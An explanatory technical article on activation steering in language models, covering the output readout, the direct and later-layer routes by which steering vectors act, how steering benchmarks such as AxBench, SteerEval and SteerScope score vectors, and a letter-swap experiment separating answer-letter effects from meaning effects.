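# Activation steering and the output readout: what steering benchmarks measure and what orthogonality tests can show

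## What does it mean to say that steering acts through the output readout?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe one of the method's simplest forms in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They recorded a model's internal state on the word "Love", subtracted its state on "Hate", and added the scaled difference while the model continued other text. The vector changed the model's completion of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. Other researchers have built such vectors for refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and many other properties of text. Building the vectors takes little data, and using them adds almost no computation.

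It is less clear why steering vectors work, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges. A modest explanation is that the vector resembles the activations that the model's last step converts into high scores for words like "beautiful", so adding it raises those scores. A more ambitious one is that the model's later layers compute something different in response to the vector. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about how the model turns text into scores.

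### From text to scores

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary). The model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which works on each position separately. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a common test model in steering research, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

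Each part computes a change and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers read from it and add to it. Anything that enters the stream stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

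After the last layer two operations remain. The final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix, written $W_U$, then produces a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. It has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, so the logit is high when the two point in similar directions. Together these operations form the output readout:

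$$z = W_U\,N(h_L),$$

where $h_L$ is the residual stream after the last layer, $N$ the normalisation and $z$ the list of logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Only differences between logits matter to it. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

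### Building the vector and adding it

Suppose an experimenter wants a model to write favourable film reviews. The experimenter collects positive and negative reviews, runs each through the model, and records the residual stream after some layer $l$, for instance at the last token. The steering vector is the average over the positive reviews minus the average over the negative ones:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}\big(h_l^{+}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(h_l^{-}\big).$$

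This is the difference of means, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used estimator. Its best-known form, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages over matched pairs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 250 pairs per behaviour. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with two different answers filled in, and the state was recorded at the answer token in layer 13.

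The subtraction cancels what the two sets of reviews have in common on average, such as being in English and about films. It keeps every average difference, including unwanted ones. Positive reviews use "wonderful" more often, for example, and may cover a different mix of genres. The state at a given token also carries information about the next token, so $v$ may combine information that a word of praise is likely next with any representation of the reviewer's opinion, and the subtraction does not separate the two.

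To steer, the experimenter replaces $h_l$ with $h_l + \alpha v$ and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes towards bad reviews. CAA adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Turner and colleagues add it at only some positions. Most experimenters choose a layer near the middle. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, reports steering at layer 40 so that half the network remains to act on the vector, a reason that assumes the later layers matter.

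### Two routes to the same output

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the steered final state splits into a sum. Let $f_k$ be what layer $k$ adds, given the state it receives. Leaving the other token positions out of the notation, the unsteered final state is

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k>l} f_k(h_{k-1}).$$

With steering, the starting point becomes $h_l + \alpha v$, and each later layer receives an altered state $h'_{k-1}$. The new final state is

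$$h'_L = h_L + \alpha v + D, \qquad D = \sum_{k>l}\big[f_k(h'_{k-1}) - f_k(h_{k-1})\big].$$

So $D$ is the total change that later layers make because $v$ was added. Ignoring the normalisation, the change in the logits is $\alpha W_U v + W_U D$. The first term is the direct route, where the readout acts on $\alpha v$ itself, and the second is the later-layer route, where it acts on $D$.

A toy model with a residual stream of only two numbers illustrates the difference between the direct and indirect routes. Let the unembedding row for "great" be $(1, 0)$ and the row for "dull" be $(-1, 0)$, and let the two words start with equal logits. The experimenter adds $v = (0.5, 2)$ at strength 1. This directly raises the logit for "great" by 0.5 and lowers the logit for "dull" by 0.5, creating a gap of 1. The second number in $v$ has no direct effect on either logit. Now suppose a later layer responds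 to that second number by adding $(1.5, 0)$ to the stream, which widens the gap by 3, to 4. "Great" is now about 55 times as likely as "dull", whereas the direct route alone would have made it about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who saw only the generated reviews could not tell how much each route contributed.

In this model, as in any real one, a layer can change the next token only by changing the final state that the readout $W_U$ receives. "Steering acts through the unembedding" is therefore true of every successful steering vector and every successful prompt. The dispute is over whether the readout acts on $v$ itself or only on what later layers have computed from it. Finding praise words boosted at the last layer of a steered model cannot settle this, because the readout must favour those words in either case.

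This decomposition is less clean in a real model. Normalisation divides the final state by its overall size, so a long steering vector also shrinks the contribution of everything else. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because, up to a variable scaling, it merges into the neighbouring weights, but in a steering experiment that scaling differs between the steered and unsteered runs. Later layers may also erase what the experimenter added. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of attention heads and neurons that clear parts of the stream. If a layer wrote $-\alpha v$, the decomposition would show a direct term and an equal and opposite later-layer term, with no net effect on the text. Finally, if the experimenter adds the vector only at earlier tokens, $\alpha v$ is absent from the stream at the position that predicts the next word, and the entire effect arrives through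 attention, as part of $D$.

At one extreme, $D$ is zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the logits depend linearly on the steered vector, so steering only multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, before rescaling. In real models, $D$ is also zero when the vector is added after the last layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, and the vector they placed after the final layer could act only at the unembedding. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector inserted one layer earlier acted through both routes.

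For a fixed $v$, the direct term is the same whichever layer receives the vector, so if the effect changes with depth, the cause must lie in $D$ or in the normalisation. Turner and colleagues found that their wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, where over 90 percent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without steering. Steering at later layers had less effect. Part of the effect may therefore pass through later layers, but this result doesn't isolate that part, because they extracted the vector from the same layer they added it to, so the vector changed along with the depth.

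The logit lens is a common way to inspect the direct route. It applies the output readout to an intermediate state to see which tokens that state favours. For a steering vector, this means computing $W_U v$ and listing the highest-scoring tokens. The list shows which tokens the direct route would promote, but it does not reflect $D$. Results disagree on how much this reveals. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) concludes that, to steer successfully, a vector must give high weight to the target token when projected through the unembedding. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steer with over 90 percent accuracy but project to incoherent lists of tokens. These are function vectors, which are taken from prompts with worked examples and make the model perform a task without those examples. They may behave differently from a vector for sentiment.

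### Three claims that are easy to run together

Saying that "this vector controls sentiment" can mean that $v$ directly changes the logits of sentiment words, that it moves the model's state in a direction that affects the output through later layers, or that it changes a concept the model uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) draw a closely related distinction and give a different test for each interpretation.

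A direct effect on the logits is the easiest to establish. It exists if $\alpha W_U v$ substantially raises the logits of the relevant tokens relative to those of other tokens. An experimenter can test for this by adding the vector at the end of the network, where no later layer can process it.

Sensitivity through later layers depends on how those layers respond to the push. For small $\alpha$, their response is roughly proportional to the push, so $D \approx \alpha K v$, where the matrix $K$ contains the derivatives of everything they add. If the normalisation's scale stays fixed, the logits then change by about $\alpha W_U (I + K) v$. A vector can have a negligible $W_U v$ and a large $W_U K v$, like the second number in the toy example. If adding the vector before the later layers changes the output in a way the direct term cannot explain, then later computation responds to the vector,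 but this does not show what the direction represents.

The claim that $v$ changes a concept is stronger. If $v$ changes the model's representation of the reviewer's opinion, its effect on the next word should depend on how the context relates to that opinion. After "Unlike me, my brother found the film", a more favourable opinion should make a negative word more likely, because the brother disagrees with the reviewer. A vector that only promotes praise words would make "wonderful" more likely even here.

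Shih and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a task where the correct result of an edit is known exactly. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal record of one written state, left the visible text unchanged, and checked which state the model wrote after the next move. In their main model, the new state matched the move applied to the altered record on 80 percent of test items in one version of the task and 91 percent in another. With edits of the same rank in random directions, the match rate was about 2 percent. Changing the move changed the new state accordingly, which could not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one fixed answer.

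A function vector on the first version of the task produced the desired next state on 64 percent of test items, but at most 13.4 percent of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the record. Shih and colleagues point out that the model might keep a second record elsewhere, or that later layers might convert the vector into the first record. The experiment still shows that a vector can steer well without directly writing to the variable the experimenters had identified.

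### What depends on the answer

Researchers often cite steering in support of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent many human-interpretable features as directions in their activation space. Braun lists successful interventions along such directions among the main evidence for it. How strongly a successful intervention supports the hypothesis depends on how the vector changes the output. If a sentiment vector works only because it points the same way as the unembedding rows of "great", "superb" and "moving", its success shows that words of praise have similar rows. That could be true of a model that never uses a general concept of approval in its computation. An effect through later layers is better evidence, though it supports a claim about concepts only if something like the test with the brother's opinion succeeds.

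The route also affects whether steering carries over to new wordings. Apart from the normalisation, the direct contribution $\alpha W_U v$ is identical for every prompt. It promotes the same tokens in a film review and in a tax form, so it does little when the answer is a star rating or a yes or no, unless those tokens are among the ones it promotes. The later-layer contribution varies with context. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. This could let one vector produce "superb" in one prompt and "five stars" in another, but it could also make the vector fail when a rephrased question puts the model in a state to which the later layers respond differently. Braun, reviewing earlier tests, reports that steering vectors often generalise poorly to minor rephrasings,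 which either route could cause.

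## How are benchmarks for steering sentiment and other concepts built?

Any claim that a steering vector works, or stops working when a question is reworded, rests on a benchmark score. Most benchmarks follow the same procedure. The experimenter picks a property, builds a vector for it from contrasting texts, and chooses the layer and strength using a few validation prompts. The steered model then answers a separate set of prompts, and the experimenter scores the answers. For comparison, most benchmarks also score a prompt that asks for the property and a model fine-tuned to show it. A vector that does worse than a sentence of instructions has limited practical use, though it may still reveal something about the model.

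### From a property to a tuned vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using capital letters to impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral text, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. This gave 200 texts, 100 for each set of prompts. They computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15 and added it at the same layer while the model answered new prompts. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. A language model that grades text using a marking scheme is called a judge model, and most of the newer benchmarks depend on one.

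The strength $\alpha$ needs the most care. As Bas and Novak raised it from 1 to 20, the average trait score first climbed and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell all the way. Across all their trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. The trait score alone gives no hint of this damage: on personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. (On public figures steering did much worse, at 51.4 against 89.1, which Bas and Novak attribute to the factual knowledge that an impersonation needs.)

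One remedy is to compare methods at the same level of coherence. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) find the steering strength at which a model's average coherence is 80 out of 100 and compare trait scores there. They then repeat the comparison at the average coherence of prompted answers. Whether a vector seems to rival a prompt depends on how much incoherence is allowed. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same difference-of-means vector at the same layer scored 74.8 at the first level and 34.8 at the second, where prompting scored 71.6.

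Their pipeline, taken from earlier work on personality traits, also filters the training texts. The model answers each of 20 questions ten times under each of five instructions that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite, which gives 1,000 answers on each side. Judge models then discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. This should make the vector cleaner, but one of these judges also grades the steered text. If that judge overrates certain words, it favors them both when selecting the training texts and when grading the results.

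### Sentiment as a share of positive continuations

Sentiment benchmarks are older than judge models. Their historical model is a prompt set by Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*. They gathered 100,000 prompts from web text, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and labelled every continuation positive or negative with an automatic sentiment classifier. From these they built three sets:

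- 5,000 neutral prompts, for which 12 or 13 of the 25 continuations were positive
- 2,500 negative prompts, for which all 25 were negative
- 2,500 positive prompts, for which 24 or 25 were positive

To test a steering method, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, computed the percentage that the classifier labelled positive, and averaged these percentages over the prompts. A prompt with 18 positive continuations scores 72%.

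The negative prompts are meant to make the task hard, and methods score much lower on them. The full DExperts method raised the share of positive text on neutral prompts from 50 percent to 94 percent, but reached only 36 percent on negative prompts. A weaker variant, which only steered away from negative text, reached 61 percent on neutral prompts and 4 percent on negative ones. A benchmark with only neutral prompts would therefore make many methods look stronger than they are. The unsteered model scores exactly zero on negative prompts because of how Liu and colleagues selected them. A fresh batch of continuations would probably score slightly higher.

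A model could raise its sentiment score by repeating "wonderful" 20 times, so Liu and colleagues also measured fluency and diversity. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower (better) when a larger model gives the text a higher probability. Positive steering with DExperts raised perplexity from 29 to 46. They measured diversity by counting distinct words and word sequences.

The classifier is itself a source of error because, as Liu and colleagues report, it learned sentiment from film reviews. On negative prompts, a model they had fine-tuned on positive film reviews scored highest, at 44 percent, but they observed that it tended to turn every text towards films. Some of its score may therefore reflect a resemblance to film reviews more than a change of sentiment. For this reason, they had human raters compare pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from another method.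 The raters also judged DExperts better at turning negative prompts positive.

DExperts steers a model by changing only its logits, and it scores over 90 on this benchmark's neutral prompts. A steering vector with a similar score therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the later layers for its effect.

### Two answers and a difference of logits

The multiple-choice format of CAA requires neither sampled text nor a classifier. Each item is a question with two possible answers, marked A and B, one of which shows the behaviour. For sycophancy, a user might call their own poem a masterpiece and ask for an opinion, with answer A agreeing and answer B pointing out faults. The experimenter reads off the model's logits for the two letters and computes the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour:

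$$\log \frac{P(\mathrm{A})}{P(\mathrm{B})} = z_{\mathrm{A}} - z_{\mathrm{B}}.$$

The log-odds of A over B equal the difference between their logits because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels. The steering score is the log-odds with the vector minus the log-odds without it. Suppose the unsteered logits are 12 for A and 13 for B. The log-odds are −1, and A gets about 27 percent of the two letters' combined probability. If steering changes the logits to 13.5 and 12.5, the log-odds become +1, A's share rises to 73 percent, and the score for the item is 2.

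This score is exact and takes little compute, since it needs one run of the model with the vector and one without. But it ignores every other token, including those the model would have used to begin its own answer, which is one reason multiple-choice and free-text scores can disagree.

The format does have one property that bears on the direct route. Let $w_{\mathrm{A}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{B}}$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two letters. Leaving the normalisation aside, the direct route changes the logit of A relative to B by

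$$c = \alpha\,(w_{\mathrm{A}} - w_{\mathrm{B}})\cdot v,$$

which is the same number for every question. If A is the sycophantic answer in half of the questions and B in the other half, the direct route adds $c$ to the score in one half and subtracts it in the other, so its average contribution is zero. An average increase over such a balanced set has to come from the later layers or from the normalisation.

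Normalisation can account for some of the effect of steering. A long vector shrinks every difference between logits, which alone raises a negative average difference towards zero, but never above it. If a model leans against the sycophantic answers without steering and favours them with it, the model must therefore be using its later layers, provided that the sycophantic answers are balanced across the answer letters. This argument fails if the sycophantic answer always has the same letter. Even with balanced letters, the result doesn't show that the vector represents sycophancy, because later layers could respond to something else that accompanies the sycophantic answers.

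### AxBench and the harmonic mean

Most concepts have no ready-made classifier. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods across 500 concepts, which are taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its label is a short description of the texts in which it is active. Most published comparisons steer Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google, at layer 20.

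For each concept the training data consist of 72 pairs of responses to the same instruction. A language model writes one response that works in the concept and another that avoids any mention of it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, who reuse these templates, reproduce their wording. The template for the positive response asks for a connection to the concept even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent. For the test, the steered model answers general instructions from AlpacaEval, an existing collection of user requests. GPT-4o-mini then grades each answer three times, from 0 to 2: for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

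$$O = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}},$$

with $O = 0$ if any grade is zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 2 give 2. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2$, a little below their ordinary average of 1.33. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves the concept out has grades of 0, 2 and 2, and it scores 0, exactly like gibberish that mentions the concept. This prevents a method from making up for ruined text with a high concept grade.

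AxBench's three grades are separate judgements. Under the grading instructions, the concept grade excludes grammar and logical coherence, and the relevance grade covers only the topic. If the concept is tennis and the instruction asks how to make soup, a sound recipe with a stray sentence about rackets could earn high grades on all three. AxBench thus gives credit for text that contains both the concept and an answer, whether or not the two are related.

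Agreement between the judge model and human raters is moderate. Yang and colleagues report that the AxBench team had five people grade 30 steered texts each. The correlation was 0.57 between the human raters and 0.58 between the judge model and the raters. On this evidence, the judge model is about as good as a single rater, but the raters often disagreed with each other.

Heyman and Vandeputte collected the following scores on the two Gemma models. The first six rows are the original AxBench results, and the last three are results for later methods.

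| Method | How it steers | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction for the concept | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Retrains the weights on examples | 0.714 | no score listed |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and to steer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | Adds the average difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
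| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the direction of the feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| RePS, single vector | Trains a vector on preferred and rejected answers | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | A second network produces the vector from a description | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | Trains vectors at all layers to imitate the effect of a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.178 over individual answers means that between 9 and 18 percent of them scored above zero. At least four out of five answers steered with a difference of means on the smaller model therefore scored zero on at least one of the three grades. For prompting on the same model, between 37 and 73 percent of answers scored above zero.

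Prompting ranked first on both models in the original results. Later methods overtook it by a small margin. The best of them, A-PSR, learns from the changes that a successful prompt makes to the model's internal state. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute its lead over prompting to higher concept grades, though relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller model.

RePS adds one fixed vector at one layer, as the difference of means does, yet scores almost three times as high on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte reached 0.903 with another fixed vector, which they trained to reproduce the effect of prompts. Since adding a fixed vector can work this well, much of the weakness of the difference of means comes from how it picks a direction. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in existing text. Methods such as the difference of means did best, so a direction that detects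 a concept well can still steer poorly.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts the low score of sparse autoencoders. With features selected and labelled under supervision, sparse autoencoders came close to the LoRA reference score. This would not change which method leads, since LoRA trails prompting on both models, but it suggests that the original comparison partly measured the quality of the labels. AxBench adds a feature's direction and then grades the text against the feature's label. A wrong label therefore penalises sparse autoencoders in particular, because the other methods learn from texts that a language model wrote to fit the label.

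Wrong or vague labels are a realistic worry. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 65,536 features of an autoencoder for a newer Gemma model and kept 16,261. They describe many of the rest as impossible to interpret, although they also removed features that were active too rarely or too often.

### Broad intentions and exact words

AxBench treats all its concepts alike, whether broad or specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that covers sentiment, personality and language features at three levels of specificity. For enthusiasm, level 1 requires only an enthusiastic answer, level 2 prescribes a manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and level 3 requires the word "hooray". Each domain has eight concepts at each level, 72 in all, and each concept has 70 training, 5 validation and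 30 test examples.

A difference of means also captures unwanted differences between the two sides of the contrast, so Xu and colleagues tried to limit them. They rewrote the questions so that the wording would not hint at the concept, and they kept each pair of answers as similar as possible apart from the concept. They chose the strength for each method on the validation examples. A judge model graded concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score was again the harmonic mean of the three.

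On the sentiment concepts with Gemma-2-9B, steering with the difference of means scored 2.92 at level 1, 2.68 at level 2 and 0.08 at level 3. A plain prompt scored 3.18, 3.39 and 2.99. RePS fell less steeply, from 3.21 to 1.64. The unsteered model already scored 1.61 at level 1, more than half of either steering method's score. Steering scores dropped similarly in the other two domains and with the other two models. At level 1, steering sometimes matched or beat prompting, and Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting did so well on AxBench partly because many of its concepts are specific.

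The simplest account of the direct route does not easily explain the failure at level 3. If a difference-of-means vector mainly raises the logits of the words that distinguish the two sets of training texts, a single required word should be an easy target. Two things could explain the failure even if this account is right. First, "hooray" takes up only a token or two of an answer, so it contributes little to the vector if the average runs over all the tokens. Second, a strong constant push towards the word would promote it at every position and destroy fluency. Xu and colleagues note that the concept grade often stayed low at level 3 even when they increased the strength and the text deteriorated, which fits the first explanation better than the second. They did not measure the logits that the vector raises directly, so their experiment cannot show whether the vector promoted "hooray" at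 all.

### Side effects and other languages

A vector for one property can change others. In AxBench, such changes can show up only as a loss of relevance or fluency. SteeringSafety (2026) tests whether steering one safety-related behaviour alters others, across nine aspects of safety. CLaS-Bench (2026) tests control over the output language in 32 languages. Yang and colleagues survey these benchmarks and describe each as covering one part of the problem. They built a broader suite, SteerScope, which appeared in October 2026.

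SteerScope has 15 measures, including the AxBench concept grade. Eleven track side effects: relevance, fluency, language understanding, factual knowledge, simple mathematics, precise instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. The last three measure how well steering transfers to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data. Yang and colleagues applied the suite to 23 methods on the AxBench concepts, again with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at layer 20.

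They summarised the side effects by expressing each loss as a fraction of its measure's range and averaging the eleven fractions. They found that any activation steering method that reached a higher concept grade than prompting also had larger side effects. A-PSR, the leader on AxBench, raised the concept grade by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. For most methods with an adjustable strength, the concept grade and the side effects rose together.

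An average over eleven measures can hide a large loss in one of them. In the language test, A-PSR's English answers lost 0.48 of the 2 available points for relevance, which is 24 percent of the range but would add only 0.02 to the average. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8 percent of the draws that favoured no particular kind of weighting, no other method beat prompting on both concept grade and damage. With weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure was 89 percent on the smaller model and 92 percent on the larger. Prompting passes this test even if other methods get higher concept grades, as long as they all do more damage, and someone who needs a higher grade may still accept that damage.

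For the AxBench-style score and the language tests, Yang and colleagues chose one steering strength per method using the full set of English evaluation prompts. They did not use a separate validation set, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the English results.

The language test on the smaller model gives the most suggestive result on the question of routes. Yang and colleagues trained the vectors on the usual data and compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Steering with the difference of means raised the concept grade by 0.31 points in both cases. But it lowered relevance by 0.27 points on English prompts and 0.61 on the others, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. As a result, it kept only 46 percent of its overall gain on the non-English prompts, while prompting kept all of its gain.

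A vector that only promoted English words for the concept could produce this pattern. An English word in a Korean sentence would reduce fluency, but it may still get a good concept grade because the judge's instructions exclude grammar. A vector that works through the later layers and disrupts how they process Korean could also produce this pattern. Counting how often the concept appeared in English words would help separate these explanations, but none of the 15 measures does this.

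The choice of layer raises a similar difficulty. Layer 20 is 77 percent of the way through Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but only 48 percent of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. This leaves about six layers to process the vector's effect in the smaller model and about 22 in the larger one. In AxBench, difference-of-means vectors score higher on the larger model, which would be expected if the later layers produced much of the steering effect. But the larger model is also more capable in general, and the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of the additional layers.

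SteerScope includes one control, in which Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training texts and computed a difference of means from the shuffled groups. If the vector from the true labels does better, its success depends on the contrast between the texts and cannot come from disturbance alone. The control cannot distinguish between the two routes, because a real contrast can act through either.

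To test the route by which a steering vector affects the text, an experimenter would have to change what the output readout or the later layers receive from the vector and then score the text again. None of these benchmarks includes this test.

| Benchmark | What it scores | Does any item test the route? |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts prompt set (Liu and colleagues) | Share of positive continuations on neutral, negative and positive prompts; fluency and diversity | No; a method that changes only logits scores 94 on neutral prompts |
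| CAA multiple choice | Change in the log-odds of two answers | Indirectly; with balanced letters, the direct push towards one letter averages out |
| AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | Concept, relevance and fluency for 500 concepts, from 0 to 2 | No |
| SteerEval (Xu and colleagues) | Concept, instruction-following and fluency at three levels, from 0 to 4 | No; level 3 requires exact words but does not measure their direct logits |
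| SteeringSafety | Changes across nine aspects of safety | None in the description by Yang and colleagues |
| CLaS-Bench | Control of the output language in 32 languages | None in the description by Yang and colleagues |
| SteerScope (Yang and colleagues) | Concept, eleven side effects, transfer to other languages, dependence on training data | No; the shuffled-label control tests only whether the contrast matters |

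## Does a higher steering score show that the concept was controlled?

A multiple-choice steering score rises when the model gives more probability to a particular letter, but the experimenter wants to attribute the rise to what the letter stands for. If each letter has the same meaning in the texts used to build the vector and the questions used to test it, a higher score doesn't show whether the vector pushed the model towards the meaning or towards the letter.

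In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by freezing a steering vector and then changing what the answer letters meant. Their main dataset, NormBank, contains judgements about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. The model reads a scenario and three options (A for taboo, B for normal, C for expected), followed by the word "Answer:".

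They built a vector from taboo to expected by averaging the residual stream at the end of this prompt over scenarios where the right label is "expected", then subtracting the average over matching scenarios where it is "taboo". They built two more vectors the same way, from taboo to normal and from normal to expected. The prompts end just before the model writes its answer, so the vector may combine a judgement about the scenario with preparation to write the letter C.

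### Moving the letters under a frozen vector

Suppose the options now read A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If the taboo-to-expected vector pushes towards the meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it pushes towards the letter it was built with, it should raise C relative to A, even though C now means "normal". Writing $\Delta s$ for the change that steering makes to a letter's log-probability, the two effects under this assignment are

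$$\text{meaning effect} = \Delta s(\mathrm{A}) - \Delta s(\mathrm{B}), \qquad \text{letter effect} = \Delta s(\mathrm{C}) - \Delta s(\mathrm{A}).$$

Both come from the same runs of the model, so differences in steering strength or layer can't explain a gap between them. Gao and colleagues computed them for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 512 test pairs for each vector. They added the vector once, at the final token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the layers. They then subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length from each effect.

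Under the original letter assignment, the two effects are both 4.63, which multiplies the odds of the target letter by about 100. The table gives the averages under the other five assignments. Its last column is calculated from the letter effect for comparison.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Letter effect | Meaning effect | Meaning effect if only letters mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
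| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.50 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | −1.54 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 0 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

The letter effect stays between 3.00 and 4.13, while the meaning effect ranges from −0.97 to 2.18. When the letter is given a different meaning, most of the gain from steering still goes to that letter. An experimenter who tested only with the original letters would have reported the gain as a large increase in control over social judgement.

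The last column gives the meaning effect predicted for a vector that affects only letters, which is not always zero. Under the second assignment in the table, for example, A means "expected" and B means "taboo". If the taboo-to-expected vector raises C by 1.5, lowers A by 1.5 and leaves B unchanged, "expected" loses 1.5 relative to "taboo". When two letters only swap meanings, the three vectors' contributions cancel. The measured values are all at or above these predictions, so the vectors probably also push somewhat towards the meaning. The predictions assume that the third letter moves to halfway between the other two. A general push away from A would also raise the figure of 2.18, because A keeps its meaning in that row.

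The letters always appeared in the same order, so the vector might have been pushing the model towards a row rather than a letter. Gao and colleagues therefore crossed the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A, B, C; X, Y, Z; and 1, 2, 3), treating Z and 3 as the counterparts of C. This gave 108 conditions per vector. In every model, the effect on the symbol was larger than the effect on the row. The effect on the symbol also shrank when the symbols changed, falling in Mistral-7B from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and to 0.32 with numerals. It is therefore mostly specific to the letters present when the vector was built. Gao and colleagues caution that the smaller effect on other symbols is not evidence that the model represents an abstract position in a list.

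The models could have produced a similar result if they understood the scenarios too poorly to judge them by meaning. Without steering, their average accuracy was only 47 to 51 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had solved under all six letter assignments, the symbol effect was still larger than the meaning effect, by an average of 0.43 over the 108 conditions.

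### The output-sensitive subspace

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector that produces the letter effect. For a given prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits with respect to the residual stream at the steered layer:

$$g = \nabla_h\,\big[z_{\mathrm{C}} - z_{\mathrm{A}}\big].$$

This is the direction in which a small change to the state raises C relative to A fastest. The gradient is computed back through all the later layers, so it includes both routes to the output. If the normalisation's scale is held fixed, the gradient equals $(I+K)^{\top}(w_{\mathrm{C}} - w_{\mathrm{A}})$, where $K$ is again the derivatives of what the later layers add. The unembedding rows alone would give $w_{\mathrm{C}} - w_{\mathrm{A}}$.

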